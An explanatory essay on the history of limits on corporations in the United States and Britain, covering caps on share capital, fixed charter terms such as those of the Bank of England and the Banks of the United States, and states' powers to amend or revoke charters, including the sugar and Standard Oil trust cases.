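Some capital caps appeared in individual charters, and others in general laws that set one maximum for every company of a given kind. Both kinds of cap limited the share capital a company could raise but not how much it could own or earn, so a profitable company could grow far beyond its cap.

### What a cap measured

A company's share capital is the number of its shares multiplied by their face value, or par value. A company with 1,000 shares of $100 each has a share capital of $100,000. Authorised capital is the most that the company may issue, issued capital is what it has issued so far, and paid-in capital is what shareholders have paid the company for their shares. Caps on share capital normally applied to the authorised amount. The three amounts can differ widely. In *Cudahy Co. v. Hinkle* (1929), Justice McReynolds described a company that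 had issued less than $30 million of its $45 million authorised capital.

Share capital can be a poor measure of a company's size, as the Ford Motor Company shows. Ford started in 1903 with $100,000 of paid-in capital, of which $49,000 was cash and the rest was patents, machinery and contracts. In 1908 it raised its share capital to $2 million by giving its shareholders $1.9 million of new shares, which brought in no new money. By the summer of 1916 it had more than $132 million of assets, according to Justice Ostrander in *Dodge v. Ford Motor Co.* (Michigan Supreme Court, 1919). Michigan then capped share capital at $25 million. Ford's assets were more than five times the cap, but its share capital was only 8% of it.

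A cap on share capital did not cover debt or market value either. A company that borrows $50,000 has more money to work with but the same share capital. Its shares may sell for many times their par value if investors expect large profits.

Davis found that early American charters commonly limited a company's real estate to a stated sum, to a multiple of its share capital, or to what its business needed. These limits could be generous. New Jersey, for example, allowed one manufacturing society enough land to become a land company.

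### The caps and when they ended

Justice Brandeis collected the figures for many states in his U.S. Supreme Court dissent in *Liggett*. The table combines his figures with some from Ostrander's history of the Michigan law.

| State | First cap under a general law | Later caps | Removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York | $100,000 for certain manufacturers (1811) | $2 million under a general business law (1875); $5 million (1881) | 1890 |
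| Massachusetts | $200,000 for manufacturing and mining (1851) | $500,000 (1855); $1 million for manufacturers (1871) | 1899 for manufacturers; 1903 for others |
| Pennsylvania | $500,000 (1863) | $1 million, or $5 million for iron and steel (1874) | 1905 |
| Michigan | $100,000 for mining and metal companies (1846) | For manufacturers, $500,000 (1853), rising in steps to $25 million (1903) and $50 million (1917) | 1921 |

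Legislatures often set different caps for different trades. Brandeis thought the caps were guesses at how much capital an efficient business in each trade would need. In 1870 Massachusetts allowed $1 million for a company that carried goods, but only $5,000 for one that dug ditches or bred herring. New York raised its cap for ocean shipping companies from $2 million in 1852 to $20 million in 1867, then cut it to $4 million in 1875.

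In 1911 Vermont replaced its $1 million cap with a more flexible rule. A company could have more than $10 million in capital only if a judge of the state's supreme court did not think that this much would tend to create a monopoly or restrain competition. The legislature repealed the rule four years later.

In 1860, 27 states and territories had general incorporation laws for manufacturers, but only eleven of these laws (41%) set a maximum size, according to *Corporation Law and the Shift toward Open Access* (Hilt 2017). Brandeis therefore exaggerated when he wrote that caps were "long universal". Six of the nine southern laws had a cap, but none of the four mid-Atlantic laws did, including New York's and Pennsylvania's. New York's later caps came from a separate law of 1875.

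Pennsylvania, Illinois and Tennessee later added caps to general incorporation laws that had started without them. Pennsylvania's first general law, passed in 1849, had no maximum until 1863.

### Growing without issuing shares

Suppose a company has a cap of $100,000 and has sold shares for the full amount. It has no debts and earns a profit of 10% a year on its assets. If it reinvests all its profit, its assets after *n* years are $100,000 × 1.1ⁿ.

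| End of year | Assets if it reinvests all its profit | Assets if it pays out half as dividends |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| 7 | $194,872 | $140,710 |
| 10 | $259,374 | $162,889 |
| 20 | $672,750 | $265,330 |

The company that reinvests all its profits doubles its assets in a little over seven years and has about 6.7 times its original assets after twenty. It stays within the cap because it issues no new shares.

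A cap on total assets would have stopped this growth. If the limit were $200,000, the company would reach it during the eighth year. It would have to pay out $14,359 of that year's profit, and then $20,000 every year for as long as it kept earning 10%. The shareholders could invest their dividends in another company, so their total wealth could keep growing, but one management would no longer control all of it.

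In *Dodge v. Ford*, the Dodge brothers, who owned a tenth of Ford's shares, argued that Michigan already had a limit of this kind because its $25 million cap covered reinvested profits as well as money from shareholders. The trial judge agreed. He reasoned that the law would otherwise treat companies unequally by letting an old company grow to a size it denied to a new one. This objection was serious because a new carmaker could raise at most $25 million to compete with Ford, which had $132 million.

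The Michigan Supreme Court rejected the argument. Ostrander held that the statute limited only the capital shareholders put in. He wrote that the legislature might have disliked a company that started out very large, but could hardly have objected to one that made money. He also thought that limiting the use of profits would be impracticable, because even the Dodges' side conceded that a company would need some leeway, and he saw no way to decide how much. A company might also issue shares in exchange for an untested patent that later turned out to be worth more than the cap.

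A legislature could have dealt with some of these difficulties by writing the leeway into the law, for example by giving a company two years to pay out the excess. It would also have needed better information. Hilt found that 55% of the general laws in 1860 required annual reports, which typically gave a company's paid-in capital and debts. An official could have used those figures to check a cap on shares or borrowing, but not one on total assets.

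Shareholders could also check a company's growth by suing for dividends. Ostrander quoted a legal treatise's view that a company formed with $100,000 would depart from its founders' intentions if it held back profits until it had amassed $500,000, unless accumulating profits was its main purpose. The company in the illustration above would pass that figure in its seventeenth year. The court ordered Ford to pay a special dividend. But the right to sue did not limit a company whose shareholders were happy to let it grow.

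### Borrowing, sister companies and amending acts

Borrowing was an even quicker way to grow. Ostrander pointed out that a company with $50 million of share capital could borrow another $50 million and use it for the cost of the interest. Hilt found that 48% of the general laws in 1860 limited a company's debts, usually to the amount of its capital or a multiple of it. If a company with $100,000 of share capital could borrow no more than that, it could raise at most $200,000 from shareholders and lenders. These limits existed mainly to protect creditors, but they also made capital caps more effective. Almost half the states still limited corporate debt in 1903.

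The owners of a company that had reached its cap could also set up a sister company. Three companies capped at $100,000 each could raise $300,000 between them, and the same people could own and run all three. This arrangement was awkward to maintain because each company needed its own accounts and directors, and the companies could end up with different owners as shareholders died or sold out. The restrictions on buying other companies' shares also made it hard for one company to keep the group together by owning the rest.

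A company could also ask the legislature for a higher cap. In a case about a horse-drawn railway, Justice Bradley of the U.S. Supreme Court called an increase beyond the charter's limit "so organic and fundamental" that directors alone could not make it without express authority. Michigan's 1853 general incorporation law let shareholders vote to increase the capital, but only up to the statutory maximum. In most states with a cap, Hilt writes, a business that wanted to be very large had to seek a special charter. The legislature could then examine the biggest companies one by one while everyone else registered freely, but this also brought back the lobbying that came with special charters.

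### The Standard Oil trust

The trust kept sister companies together. In 1882 the shareholders of the Standard Oil companies handed their shares to nine trustees, including John D. Rockefeller, in return for certificates entitling them to a portion of the whole group's profits. The trustees voted all the shares, so they could choose every company's directors and run the group as one business. No company had to own shares in another. The trust was not a corporation, so it had no charter that a legislature could have used to limit its size.

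Standard Oil does not seem to have created the trust to get around a capital cap. According to the reference publisher EBSCO, its main company, Standard Oil of Ohio, could not legally own property or shares outside the state, although the business was almost nationwide. The group's leaders had been putting shares of other companies in the names of individual trustees since 1873. They reorganised this arrangement in 1879, when about thirty corporations held the group's property.

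But the same device would have worked just as well to get around a cap. If thirty companies had each stayed within a $1 million limit, one set of trustees could have controlled $30 million of share capital without any company breaking the law.

The trustees began winding up the Standard Oil trust in 1892, after a ruling by Ohio's supreme court. They divided their holdings into 972,500 parts. Rockefeller was entitled to 256,854 of these, so he would receive about 26% of the trustees' shares in each company. Each of the other certificate holders also received a proportion that was the same for every company. The companies therefore had the same owners, who could still work together without trustees.

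### How often caps held companies back

The evidence on whether the cap on capital led manufacturers to seek special charters is indirect. By 1848, 362 companies had formed under New York's 1811 general law for manufacturers, which capped their capital at $100,000. Another 150 manufacturers had special charters. Hilt counts only 28 of these from before 1811, so roughly 120 manufacturers went to the legislature even though a general law existed. Some presumably wanted more than $100,000 of capital, but others may have been in trades the law did not cover or may have wanted different terms.

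The frequent increases also suggest that some companies were likely to reach the caps. Michigan raised its limit for manufacturers several times between 1853 and 1917, and New York raised its cap for ocean shipping tenfold in fifteen years. But legislators may have acted for a handful of large companies, or for promoters who were planning one. Ford, the most striking case of growth in these sources, never came near Michigan's limit. Caps probably made little difference to most companies and mattered mainly to ventures that needed a lot of money before they had earned any.

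### Why states dropped their caps

Brandeis argued that the leading industrial states gave up their limits on corporate size and powers because they thought the limits were futile, not because they thought them harmful. A company that disliked New York's terms could get a charter in New Jersey and do business in New York as a foreign corporation, meaning one chartered in another state or country. Smaller states that wanted the fees from these charters began what Brandeis called a race "not of diligence, but of laxity", loosening their laws and advertising them. The industrial states then loosened their own laws to avoid losing all the revenue and control that came with chartering companies at home.

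He had good evidence for several states. New York removed its cap in 1890, after companies had begun leaving for New Jersey. In 1892 its governor approved a special charter for General Electric, partly because the company would otherwise have incorporated in New Jersey. A Massachusetts committee complained in 1903 that businesses were using other states' laws to the detriment of their own. Michigan's governor told the legislature in 1921 that most of the state's business corporations were organising elsewhere and coming back as foreign corporations, and the legislature abolished the cap that year.

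However, the governor also complained that Michigan's corporation laws were inadequate for "modern needs and requirements". So at least one of Brandeis's own witnesses thought the old rules were harmful as well as easy to avoid.

Brandeis's explanation works less well for states that acted earlier. Iowa's general law of 1847 had no cap, and Ohio dropped its limits on capital in 1852. Hilt explains that a corporation could not easily operate then in a state that had not chartered it, so it could not shop around for a charter as companies did later. Investors could still move a business to a nearby state, which put some pressure on legislatures. But Hilt thinks Iowa's Democrats probably wanted many new corporations to form, so that a charter would stop being a privilege of the few. If they feared privilege more than size, they had little reason to want a cap.

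Capital caps were also probably not the main reason companies left New York. A New York legislative committee reported in 1897 that trusts had moved to New Jersey because its law let one corporation buy another's shares. New York had abolished its general cap seven years earlier, and companies had kept leaving. This supports Brandeis's broader claim about competition between states, but suggests that the cap was a minor part of that competition.

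*The statutory foundations of corporate capitalism, 1865-1900*, a dissertation that tracked the corporation laws of 35 states over 35 years, found that states whose capital was concentrated in a few firms were more likely to lift restrictions. Large firms may have lobbied for laws that suited them. Their departure would also have hurt a state most, so this finding is compatible with Brandeis's account. The dissertation also found that New Jersey had mostly combined provisions that already existed in other states.

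Brandeis thought removing the limits had helped create giant corporations. He cited an estimate that 200 companies, each with more than $90 million of assets, directly controlled about a quarter of the national wealth. But the caps had never limited assets, and Ford's assets had passed $90 million in a state that still had a cap. Caps would have been a greater obstacle to companies that grew by merger, which often issued new shares to pay for the businesses they bought. The seven largest trusts of 1904 all had New Jersey charters, and their combined capitalisation was more than $2.5 billion, an average of over $350 million each. Michigan's cap at the time would have limited each to $25 million.

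## Setting an expiry date

A company that kept within its capital cap could keep growing as long as its charter lasted, so many legislatures also set a date for the charter to end. A bank with a twenty-year charter still had the perpetual succession that Blackstone described, because it carried on regardless of changes in its members until the charter expired.

Bodenhorn (2010), in *Federal and State Commercial Banking Policy in the Federalist Era and Beyond*, gives three reasons why American legislatures wanted fixed terms. Many people thought a charter was a contract that the state could not alter, so a perpetual one would put the company permanently beyond the legislature's control. Thomas Jefferson argued that each generation should be free to make its own laws, and that it was easier to renew a good law than to repeal a bad one, since even bad laws have supporters. State governments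 also discovered that banks would pay to have their charters renewed.

### What happened when a charter expired

Under the old common-law rule, when a corporation's term ran out, its unsold land went back to whoever had granted it, or to their heirs. Its movable goods went to the crown, or in America to the state. Debts owed to the corporation and by it ceased to exist. Suppose a company had built a mill on a field it bought from a farmer, owed a lender $5,000 and was owed $8,000 by its customers. On expiry, the farmer's heirs would get the field and the mill, the state would get the cloth in the storeroom, the customers would keep their $8,000, and the lender and the shareholders would get nothing.

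Some courts did apply the rule to debts. The charter of the State Bank of North Carolina ended on 1 January 1835, during a lawsuit over an unpaid loan. The bank's cashier, who had sued in his own name, later won a judgment for $468, but the state's supreme court stopped him from collecting it because the debt had ended with the bank. The judges saw no reason to grant relief, since everyone had known the date in advance. In 1835 the Delaware Superior Court likewise blamed a bank's "supineness or neglect" for the loss of a debt that the bank could have collected or transferred in time. A careful company therefore had to call in its loans and sell its land before its charter expired.

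Other judges disliked the rule, and legislatures replaced it. In *Owen v. Smith* (1860), a New York Supreme Court case, the heirs of the people who had granted land to the Herkimer Manufacturing Company claimed it back when the company's charter expired. The judge called the old rule "very harsh and inequitable", and later courts cited the case as authority against it. In a dispute over a plank-road company's land, Judge Rapallo explained that New York's statutes made the directors trustees, who had to pay the company's debts and divide what was left among the shareholders. An 1852 Indiana statute, which the Indiana Supreme Court quoted in 1865, let an expired corporation sue, sell its property and divide its capital, "but not to continue the business".

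These statutes made a fixed term much less risky for investors. When the term ended, investors still lost the charter and any value the business had as a going concern, but they kept the proceeds of the company's property.

### Which companies got a fixed term

Legislatures set expiry dates mostly on bank charters. Bodenhorn compared eight American bank charters granted between 1781 and 1802, four of which were limited to 20 or 21 years. He did not choose them at random, so the proportion is only a rough guide. He thinks legislatures copied the time limit from the Bank of the United States. The Bank of North America started with a perpetual charter, but after a fight with Pennsylvania's legislature it had to accept a fourteen-year one.

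Legislatures had less reason to limit the life of a turnpike or bridge company, because the public wanted the road or bridge to stay open. Some of these companies had no end date. Others had charters long enough for investors to recover their money. The Charles River Bridge company in Massachusetts got forty years in 1785, later extended to seventy.

Some laws limited how long a whole class of companies could exist. New York's 1811 general law gave manufacturers at most twenty years. For a time, North Carolina limited every corporation to thirty years unless its charter said otherwise. The passage on dissolution in *The Laws of Texas, 1822-1897* gives no number of years, but it lists the end of "the time limited in its charter" as one of two ways a corporation could dissolve.

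### The Bank of England

In Britain, by contrast, a great company's charter continued past its date unless Parliament acted. The Bank of England's first charter guaranteed it eleven years from 1694. After that, Parliament could dissolve the Bank on a year's notice, but only if the government repaid the £1.2 million it had borrowed from the Bank. *Paying for Privilege* (Broz and Grossman 2003) lists nine renewals up to 1844, each setting a new date.

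| Renewal | Guaranteed until | What the government got | What the Bank got besides time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1697 | 1710 | The Bank took on about £800,000 of discounted government debt | A promise that Parliament would allow no other bank |
| 1708 | 1732 | £400,000 loan, interest-free | A ban on banks with more than six partners |
| 1713 | 1742 | Help in circulating £1.2 million of short-term government bills | A yearly fee of £8,000 and 3% interest |
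| 1742 | 1764 | £1.6 million loan, interest-free | Its privileges confirmed |
| 1764 | 1786 | £110,000 fee and a £1 million loan for two years at 3% | Its privileges confirmed |
| 1781 | 1812 | £2 million loan for three years at 3% | Its privileges confirmed |
| 1800 | 1833 | £3 million loan for six years, interest-free | Its privileges confirmed |
| 1833 | 1855 | Freedom for large deposit banks to open in London | Repayment of a quarter of the government's debt to it |
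| 1844 | 1855 | A separate department for issuing notes | Its monopoly of note issue confirmed |

The Bank of England's charter was first renewed after an attempt to create a competitor failed. In 1695 Parliament chartered a Land Bank that was also supposed to lend to the government, but its promoters could not raise the money. The Bank then got Parliament to promise that there would be no more rivals.

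War drove most of the later bargains. Six of the nine renewals fell in years that Broz and Grossman count as wartime. They estimate that a rise of one percentage point in the deficit, measured against revenue plus spending, made a renewal about 6.6% more likely in a given year. A 1% rise in the Bank's share price over the previous year made one about 13% more likely, which suggests that ministers sought more from the Bank when its monopoly looked valuable. Nine renewals are very few for this kind of statistical work, but the terms in the table fit the same pattern. O'Brien and Palma (2022), in *Not an ordinary bank but a great engine of state*, also stress how much credit the Bank gave the British state.

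The value of a renewal was hard to judge. In 1781, when the Bank of England's charter had five years left and Britain needed money for the war in America, the prime minister, Lord North, proposed to extend it to 1812 in return for a loan of £2 million at 3%. George Savile, a member for Yorkshire, objected that the government was selling privileges worth several millions for "the paltry sum of £150,000". That is what the government would save over three years, at £50,000 a year, if it otherwise had to borrow at 5.5%. North put the gain at £300,000 to £500,000 because he expected the loan to lower the interest on the navy's other borrowing as well. Savile wanted to wait for peace, when the government could get better terms. The Commons passed the renewal by 109 votes to 30.

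By 1833 the government could easily borrow from the public by selling bonds. It repaid part of its old loan from the Bank instead of asking for a new one, and it let competitors into London.

### The East India Company

Parliament also had to give notice and repay the government's debt to the East India Company before it could end the company's monopoly. In 1730 a group of merchants offered to lend the £3.2 million for this at a lower interest rate, in return for control of the trade. Bogart (2017), in *The East Indian Monopoly and the Transition from Limited Access in England*, reports that the Commons rejected the offer by 223 votes to 138. The offer still got the public better terms, because the company had to pay £200,000 for its extension and accept less interest on the debt.

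The government was less successful later in the century. Lord North first asked for a £2 million loan in return for renewal, then for £1.4 million, and threatened to end the charter when the company refused. In 1781 he settled for a single payment of £400,000 and three-quarters of any dividends above 8%. The company did not pay the £400,000 in full. It was helping to defend India against France, and more than sixty members of Parliament represented its interests.

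Manufacturers in Manchester and merchants in Liverpool wanted the trade opened, but the act of 1793 renewed the monopoly for twenty years and gave them only 3,000 tons of space a year for exports on the company's ships. The act also required the company to pay the government £500,000 a year after its shareholders had received a 10% dividend, but the government never received most of that money.

In 1813 Parliament ended the East India Company's monopoly of trade with India but kept its monopoly with China. Bogart points to 130 petitions for open trade, a government more sympathetic to free trade, and a chance event, the assassination of the prime minister, Spencer Perceval, in May 1812. In April 1812, 57% of the company's members of Parliament supported the government of the day, but only 28% did after the election that autumn.

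Tax revenue is a better explanation than the company's weakness in Parliament for why it kept its monopoly on trade with China but not India. The same members voted on both, so that weakness can't account for the difference. Between 1799 and 1810, duties on tea, which came from China, rose from 2% to 4.5% of government revenue, while duties on the company's other goods, mostly from India, fell from 2.9% to 0.2%. Manufacturers also wanted to sell their cotton cloth in India.

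Parliament ended the East India Company's China monopoly in 1833, and the company stopped trading. It went on governing British India under a new twenty-year term. An act of 1853 let it keep governing only until Parliament decided otherwise.

### The two Banks of the United States

Both Banks of the United States had charters that expired after twenty years. To renew a charter, supporters had to win a vote in each house of Congress and the president's signature, while opponents only had to block the bill.

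The first bank began asking for renewal in 1808, three years before its charter expired. Albert Gallatin, the Treasury Secretary, recommended it. But in 1811 the House rejected the bill by 65 votes to 64, and the Senate split 17 to 17 before Vice President George Clinton broke the tie by voting against it. Of 39 recorded speeches, 35 discussed whether the Constitution allowed a national bank, and little of the debate concerned what the bank should pay. Bodenhorn doubts that this was the real objection, because Gallatin and other former critics had come to support the bank. Most state banks were glad that it closed, since it had restrained their lending by collecting on their notes.

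Five years later, after an expensive war, Congress chartered the Second Bank. President Andrew Jackson raised the question of its renewal in his first annual message in 1829, in a passage now headed *Jackson’s First Message To The Bank*. He wrote that the bank had failed to establish "a uniform and sound currency". Nicholas Biddle, the bank's president, and his ally Senator Henry Clay could have waited until closer to 1836, but according to *National bank veto*, the bank's supporters introduced a bill in January 1832 to make Jackson take a position before that year's election.

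The bill would have given the bank another fifteen years in return for $200,000 a year. The Senate passed it by 28 votes to 20 and the House by 107 to 85. Jackson vetoed it on 10 July. *McCulloch v. Maryland* had upheld the bank in 1819, but *Jackson's Veto of the Bank of the United States Bill* describes how he insisted that a president could veto a law on constitutional grounds. The Senate then voted 22 to 19 to override him, well short of two-thirds. The bank's supporters in Congress included Senator Daniel Webster, who took fees as its lawyer while defending it. Jackson won re-election, and the federal charter expired in 1836.

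The obvious difference from Britain is how much the government needed money. Congress refused to renew the first bank's charter a year before the War of 1812. It chartered the second bank in 1816, just after a war in which the government had struggled to borrow without a national bank. When Jackson vetoed that bank's renewal, the federal government had almost paid off its debt. State banks could also hold the government's deposits, and many wanted them. The Bank of England had no comparable rival for most of the eighteenth century, and the British government would have had to repay its debt to the Bank if it dissolved it.

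But the 1811 vote was so close that if one member of the House and one senator had changed sides, the first bank would probably have survived with the same Treasury and competitors. The automatic end date also mattered, because a tied Senate was enough to close the Bank of the United States, whereas the Bank of England would have stayed in business after a tie in Parliament.

Political influence helped most when a company could threaten the government's majority, as the East India Company could in the 1780s and 1790s. It helped much less against a president who was happy to campaign against the bank.

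### What fixed terms cost

An approaching deadline discourages long-term investment. Suppose a canal company is considering a new lock that costs $100,000. Its investors want a 6% annual return, and the company will get nothing for the lock when its charter ends. With a perpetual charter, the lock has to earn $6,000 a year. With twenty years left it has to earn about $8,700, and with five years left about $23,700. The problem is smaller if the company can sell the lock or expects a renewal. The Bank of England's shares tended to fall before a renewal and rise afterwards, but Broz and Grossman found no especially dramatic pattern, perhaps because investors expected Parliament to renew.

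Renewal also let a state make demands that had little to do with how the company behaved. In 1830 the Bank of Pennsylvania had to lend the state $4 million for canals at below-market interest. It also had to keep the records of the state's debt for free, which cost it about $9,000 a year. These terms benefited the treasury at the expense of the bank's shareholders and perhaps its other borrowers.

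Expiry dates did the most harm when a large firm closed. When the first Bank of the United States closed, the country lost a bank that moved money between regions through its branches and might have lent to other banks in a crisis. Bodenhorn suggests that the Second Bank, had it survived, might have softened the panic of 1837. He also describes how a fight over renewal in the 1850s closed the State Bank of Indiana, one of the best-run banks in its region. He blames the fixed terms for all three closures and calls the disruption unwarranted. That seems right for Indiana but is less clear for the national banks, which had enough enemies that Congress might never have chartered them without an end date.

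### Why later laws allowed perpetual life

General incorporation laws took away most of the government's bargaining power at renewal. If the owners of an expiring company could register a new one and transfer the business to it, the legislature no longer had anything scarce to sell them. In that case, an end date created paperwork and legal risk without bringing the government loans or fees.

Companies also wanted to raise money for long projects. Wright lists perpetual succession first among the reasons investors were willing to buy corporations' long-term securities. *Do Business Economic Historians Understand Corporations*, however, argues that "perpetual existence" did nothing for a company's prospects of survival. Both can be right, since a permanent charter spares a good business from having to close on a fixed date even though it cannot save a badly run one. Delaware now gives corporations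 perpetual existence unless their founders choose a shorter term, though its 2026 draft for AI-run firms includes a 24-month limit.

Legislatures could also keep control without waiting for a charter to expire. North Carolina's constitution of 1868 let lawmakers end any charter granted after that year whenever they liked.

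## Keeping the power to amend or revoke a charter

A fixed term did little about a corporation that caused trouble years before its charter ran out. The legislature could try to amend or repeal the charter early, or the state could ask a court to revoke it because the corporation had broken its terms. In 1819 the U.S. Supreme Court ruled that a state could not amend a private corporation's charter without the corporation's consent. Legislatures responded by reserving the power to do so in later charters.

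### The Dartmouth College case

In 1769 the British crown chartered Dartmouth College in New Hampshire and let its trustees fill vacancies on their own board. The trustees removed the college's president, John Wheelock, in 1815. His efforts to return led the state legislature to amend the charter, according to *What Was the Dartmouth College Case Really About* (2021). A new board reinstated him, but the old trustees refused to recognise it. Each side then ran its own Dartmouth College, with its own teachers and students.

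The legislature's main act, of 27 June 1816, increased the board from 12 trustees to 21. As Chief Justice John Marshall explained in *Dartmouth College v. Woodward*, the state's executive would appoint the extra members, and a new board of overseers could control the trustees' most important acts. The old trustees sued William Woodward, a college officer who had joined the other side and kept the college's records and seal.

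The trustees relied on a clause of the Constitution that forbids states to impair the obligation of contracts, so they had to show that a charter was a contract. The U.S. Supreme Court agreed by five votes to one. Marshall reasoned that the founders had asked the crown for a charter and said that donors would give large sums once the corporation existed. The crown granted the charter, and the donors gave their property because of it. Marshall found in this exchange "every ingredient of a complete and legitimate contract". The contract survived the Revolution, and New Hampshire had broken it by changing the college's governance without its consent.

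This reasoning suits a charity whose donors gave property on stated terms. It also suits a business fairly well, since shareholders invest on the terms of the charter. Levy writes in *Dartmouth College v. Woodward 4 Wheaton 518 (1819)* that the Court seized the chance to protect all private corporations, and that it has never overruled the doctrine.

Justice Joseph Story agreed with the result but pointed out how legislatures could avoid it. According to Cotter's *Trustees of Dartmouth College v. Woodward (1819)*, Story thought a legislature could keep the power to amend a charter by inserting a clause in it. The bargain would then allow later amendments, so they would not breach it.

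### How reservation clauses spread

The reservation clause predates Story's 1819 opinion. Some charters had one before 1800, and Massachusetts included one in its 1809 law on manufacturing corporations. After 1819 legislatures used them much more. Legislators could easily forget to put the clause in a charter, or a lobbyist could get it removed, so some states passed a law that covered every future charter. New York did this in 1828 and Massachusetts in 1831. A later legislature could still make exceptions to an ordinary law, but not to a constitution, and New York put the rule in its 1846 constitution.

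These rules did not reach charters that already existed, such as the Manhattan Company's.

Courts gave states broad power under reservation clauses. *Miller v. State* (1872) closely resembled the Dartmouth case, because a legislature had again changed who chose a corporation's board. The city of Rochester could appoint four of a railway company's thirteen directors until New York's legislature raised the number to seven, which gave the city control. The U.S. Supreme Court upheld the change because the state had reserved the power to alter the charter.

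A state could also repeal a charter. Massachusetts did this to a company that ran a freight railway through Boston's streets, and let a new company take over its tracks. In *Greenwood v. Freight Co.* (1882), the Supreme Court upheld the repeal. But the new company had to pay for the tracks, and the old company's shareholders and creditors kept their rights to the rest of its property.

The Court did set some limits. In *Shields v. Ohio* (1877), a case about railway fares that the state also won, the Court required amendments to be reasonable, made in good faith and consistent with the company's purpose.

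### Charles River Bridge

The Dartmouth decision protected what a charter promised, but companies and states disagreed about how much a charter implicitly promised. The Charles River Bridge company had the right to collect tolls on its bridge between Boston and Charlestown. In 1828 the Massachusetts legislature chartered the Warren Bridge close beside it. The new bridge would become free once its builders had recovered their costs, or after six years at the latest, and few people would then pay to use the old one.

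The company argued that a right to collect tolls was worthless if the state could put a free bridge next door, so the charter must have implied a promise not to. The U.S. Supreme Court rejected this argument in 1837. Chief Justice Roger Taney held that courts should read a public grant narrowly and not add privileges the legislature had not stated. Otherwise, he warned, old turnpike companies could demand compensation from the railways that had taken their traffic. Story dissented because he thought investors would not risk money on public works if the state could destroy their income as soon as the project succeeded.

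Both had a point, but Taney's rule was more practical. A company that wanted protection from rivals could ask for it openly, as a few bridge companies had, and legislators would then know what they were granting.

### How a quo warranto case worked

A reservation clause let the legislature amend or revoke a charter even if the corporation had done nothing wrong, whereas in a quo warranto case the state had to prove misconduct to a court.

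Normally, only the attorney general could start a case to revoke a charter. A company that broke its charter kept it until a court ruled otherwise, and a private opponent could not have the charter forfeited through an ordinary lawsuit. The process was even harder in New York, where the attorney general had to choose to sue, get a court's permission and show that the case involved a public interest, as the judges explained in *People v. Ulster*, a railway case.

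The company then had to either disclaim the power in question, by denying that it claimed or used it, or justify itself by showing where it got the power. In *The Distilling and Cattle Feeding Company v. The People*, the Illinois Supreme Court would not let a company combine both answers in one plea.

The usual grounds for revoking a charter were misuser, which meant abusing the corporation's powers or neglecting its duties, and non-user, which meant not using those powers. In the Arkansas case *State v. Real Estate Bank* (1844), the court recognised no other grounds. It also excused a company that had substantially done what its charter required, or had been prevented from doing so by an act of God.

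New York's judges did not require a bad motive. In *People v. Buffalo Stone & Cement Co.* (1892), they relied on an earlier case in which a turnpike company's failure to build its road as its charter required was enough by itself. Nothing that the shareholders or officers did could take away the state's right to sue.

If the state won, the court could order ouster or forfeiture. An ouster could stop the company from using one power without affecting the rest of its business. Forfeiture took away the charter and ended the corporation, although courts sometimes called this an ouster too. After a forfeiture, a court-appointed receiver typically sold the assets, paid the creditors and gave the remainder to the shareholders. By the late nineteenth century, statutes like those that governed expired charters had largely replaced the old rule that cancelled a dissolved corporation's debts.

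### The sugar and oil cases

In 1887 the owners of more than a dozen sugar refining companies put their shares under one board of trustees, much as Standard Oil's shareholders had done. New York's attorney general sued to take away the charter of one of the companies, North River. The state's two main grounds in *People v. North River Sugar Refining Co*, both statutory, were that the company had abused its powers and had exercised privileges that the law did not give it. Judge Barrett of the New York Supreme Court ruled for the state in January 1889. A press report in Papers Past's *American Trade Trusts* called the decision a death blow to the trusts.

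The company appealed, and New York's highest court, the Court of Appeals, decided *People v. North River Sugar Refining Co.* in June 1890. Judge Finch called dissolution "corporate death" and wrote that only serious misconduct could justify it. The company mainly argued that its shareholders had joined the trust as individuals, so the company itself had done nothing. Finch rejected this because the shareholders had acted together to put the company under outside control. He also held that a corporation had no power to enter what was really a partnership with other corporations. He affirmed the order dissolving the company and saw no need to decide whether the trust was also an illegal monopoly.

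Ohio's attorney general, David Watson, sued Standard Oil of Ohio in 1890. Marcus Hanna, an influential Republican businessman, was among those who tried to talk him out of it, but Watson went ahead, according to The Observatory's *The Breaking Up of the Trust*, a chapter by the journalist Ida Tarbell.

Judge Minshall set out three questions in the Ohio Supreme Court's *State v. Standard Oil Co* (1892).

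- **Was the company a party to the trust agreement, although only its shareholders and officers had signed?** The court held that it was, because they had signed to bring the company under the trustees' control.
- **Did it have the power to join?** It did not.
- **Had the state waited too long?** It had waited too long to take away the charter, since Ohio law allowed only five years for that and the agreement dated from 1882. But the state still had time to challenge the company's use of a power that it did not have.

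The court therefore barred Standard Oil of Ohio from making or carrying out the trust agreement but let it keep its charter. The public had learned the agreement's terms only in 1888, so the deadline for forfeiting the charter had passed before Watson could have known them.

Neither order broke up the underlying business. The sugar trust's owners reorganised as a single New Jersey corporation within about six months of Finch's ruling, and Standard Oil's companies kept the same owners. Another Ohio attorney general, Frank Monnett, later accused the company of disobeying the 1892 order, but the case ended without a penalty.

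### Why large companies seldom lost their charters

It is hard to say how often states revoked charters, because the reported cases do not provide a count. Many of the companies involved had never finished a road, had stopped doing business or had already failed. North River lost its charter, but the much larger group it belonged to stayed in business. In *Distilling & Cattle Feeding Co. v. People ex rel. Moloney* (1895), the Illinois Supreme Court upheld a judgment against the whiskey trust's successor, which receivers were already running because it could not pay its debts. None of these cases permanently closed a large, solvent business.

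One reason is that forfeiture could harm people who had done nothing wrong. Suppose a company owes $500,000 and is worth $1 million as a going concern, but only $400,000 if a receiver sells its buildings and machines separately. As long as it operates, it can pay its creditors in full. If a court dissolves it and the receiver breaks it up, the creditors lose $100,000, the shareholders lose everything and the employees lose their jobs. The receiver could avoid most of this by selling the whole business to a new corporation, but then the forfeiture would have changed very little.

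Attorneys general also had good reasons not to try. They served short terms, had small staffs and faced companies that could pay for the best lawyers. They could also come under political pressure, as Watson's experience shows. Even a win might only drive the company to another state.

Remedies milder than forfeiture were usually available. An ouster like Ohio's targeted the illegal agreement without closing the refineries. From 1890, federal antitrust law also let the government attack trusts without asking a state to cancel a charter. These options made forfeiture look excessive unless a company had no legitimate business worth saving.

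Delaware's attorney general can still ask a court to revoke a charter for abuse, misuse or non-use of corporate powers, and the state's 2026 draft for AI-run firms has its own revocation rules. According to a later summary of *People v. Buffalo Stone & Cement Co*, a New York appeal court cited the sugar judgment in 1994 in a case against a company called Oliver Schools. But judges remain reluctant to use the power against a working organisation. In 2022 a New York judge refused to let the attorney general seek to dissolve the National Rifle Association, a non-profit corporation whose leaders she accused of misusing its money. He thought the alleged misconduct had mainly hurt the association and its members, and that the court could deal with it in less drastic ways.

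### Montana's ban on corporate political spending

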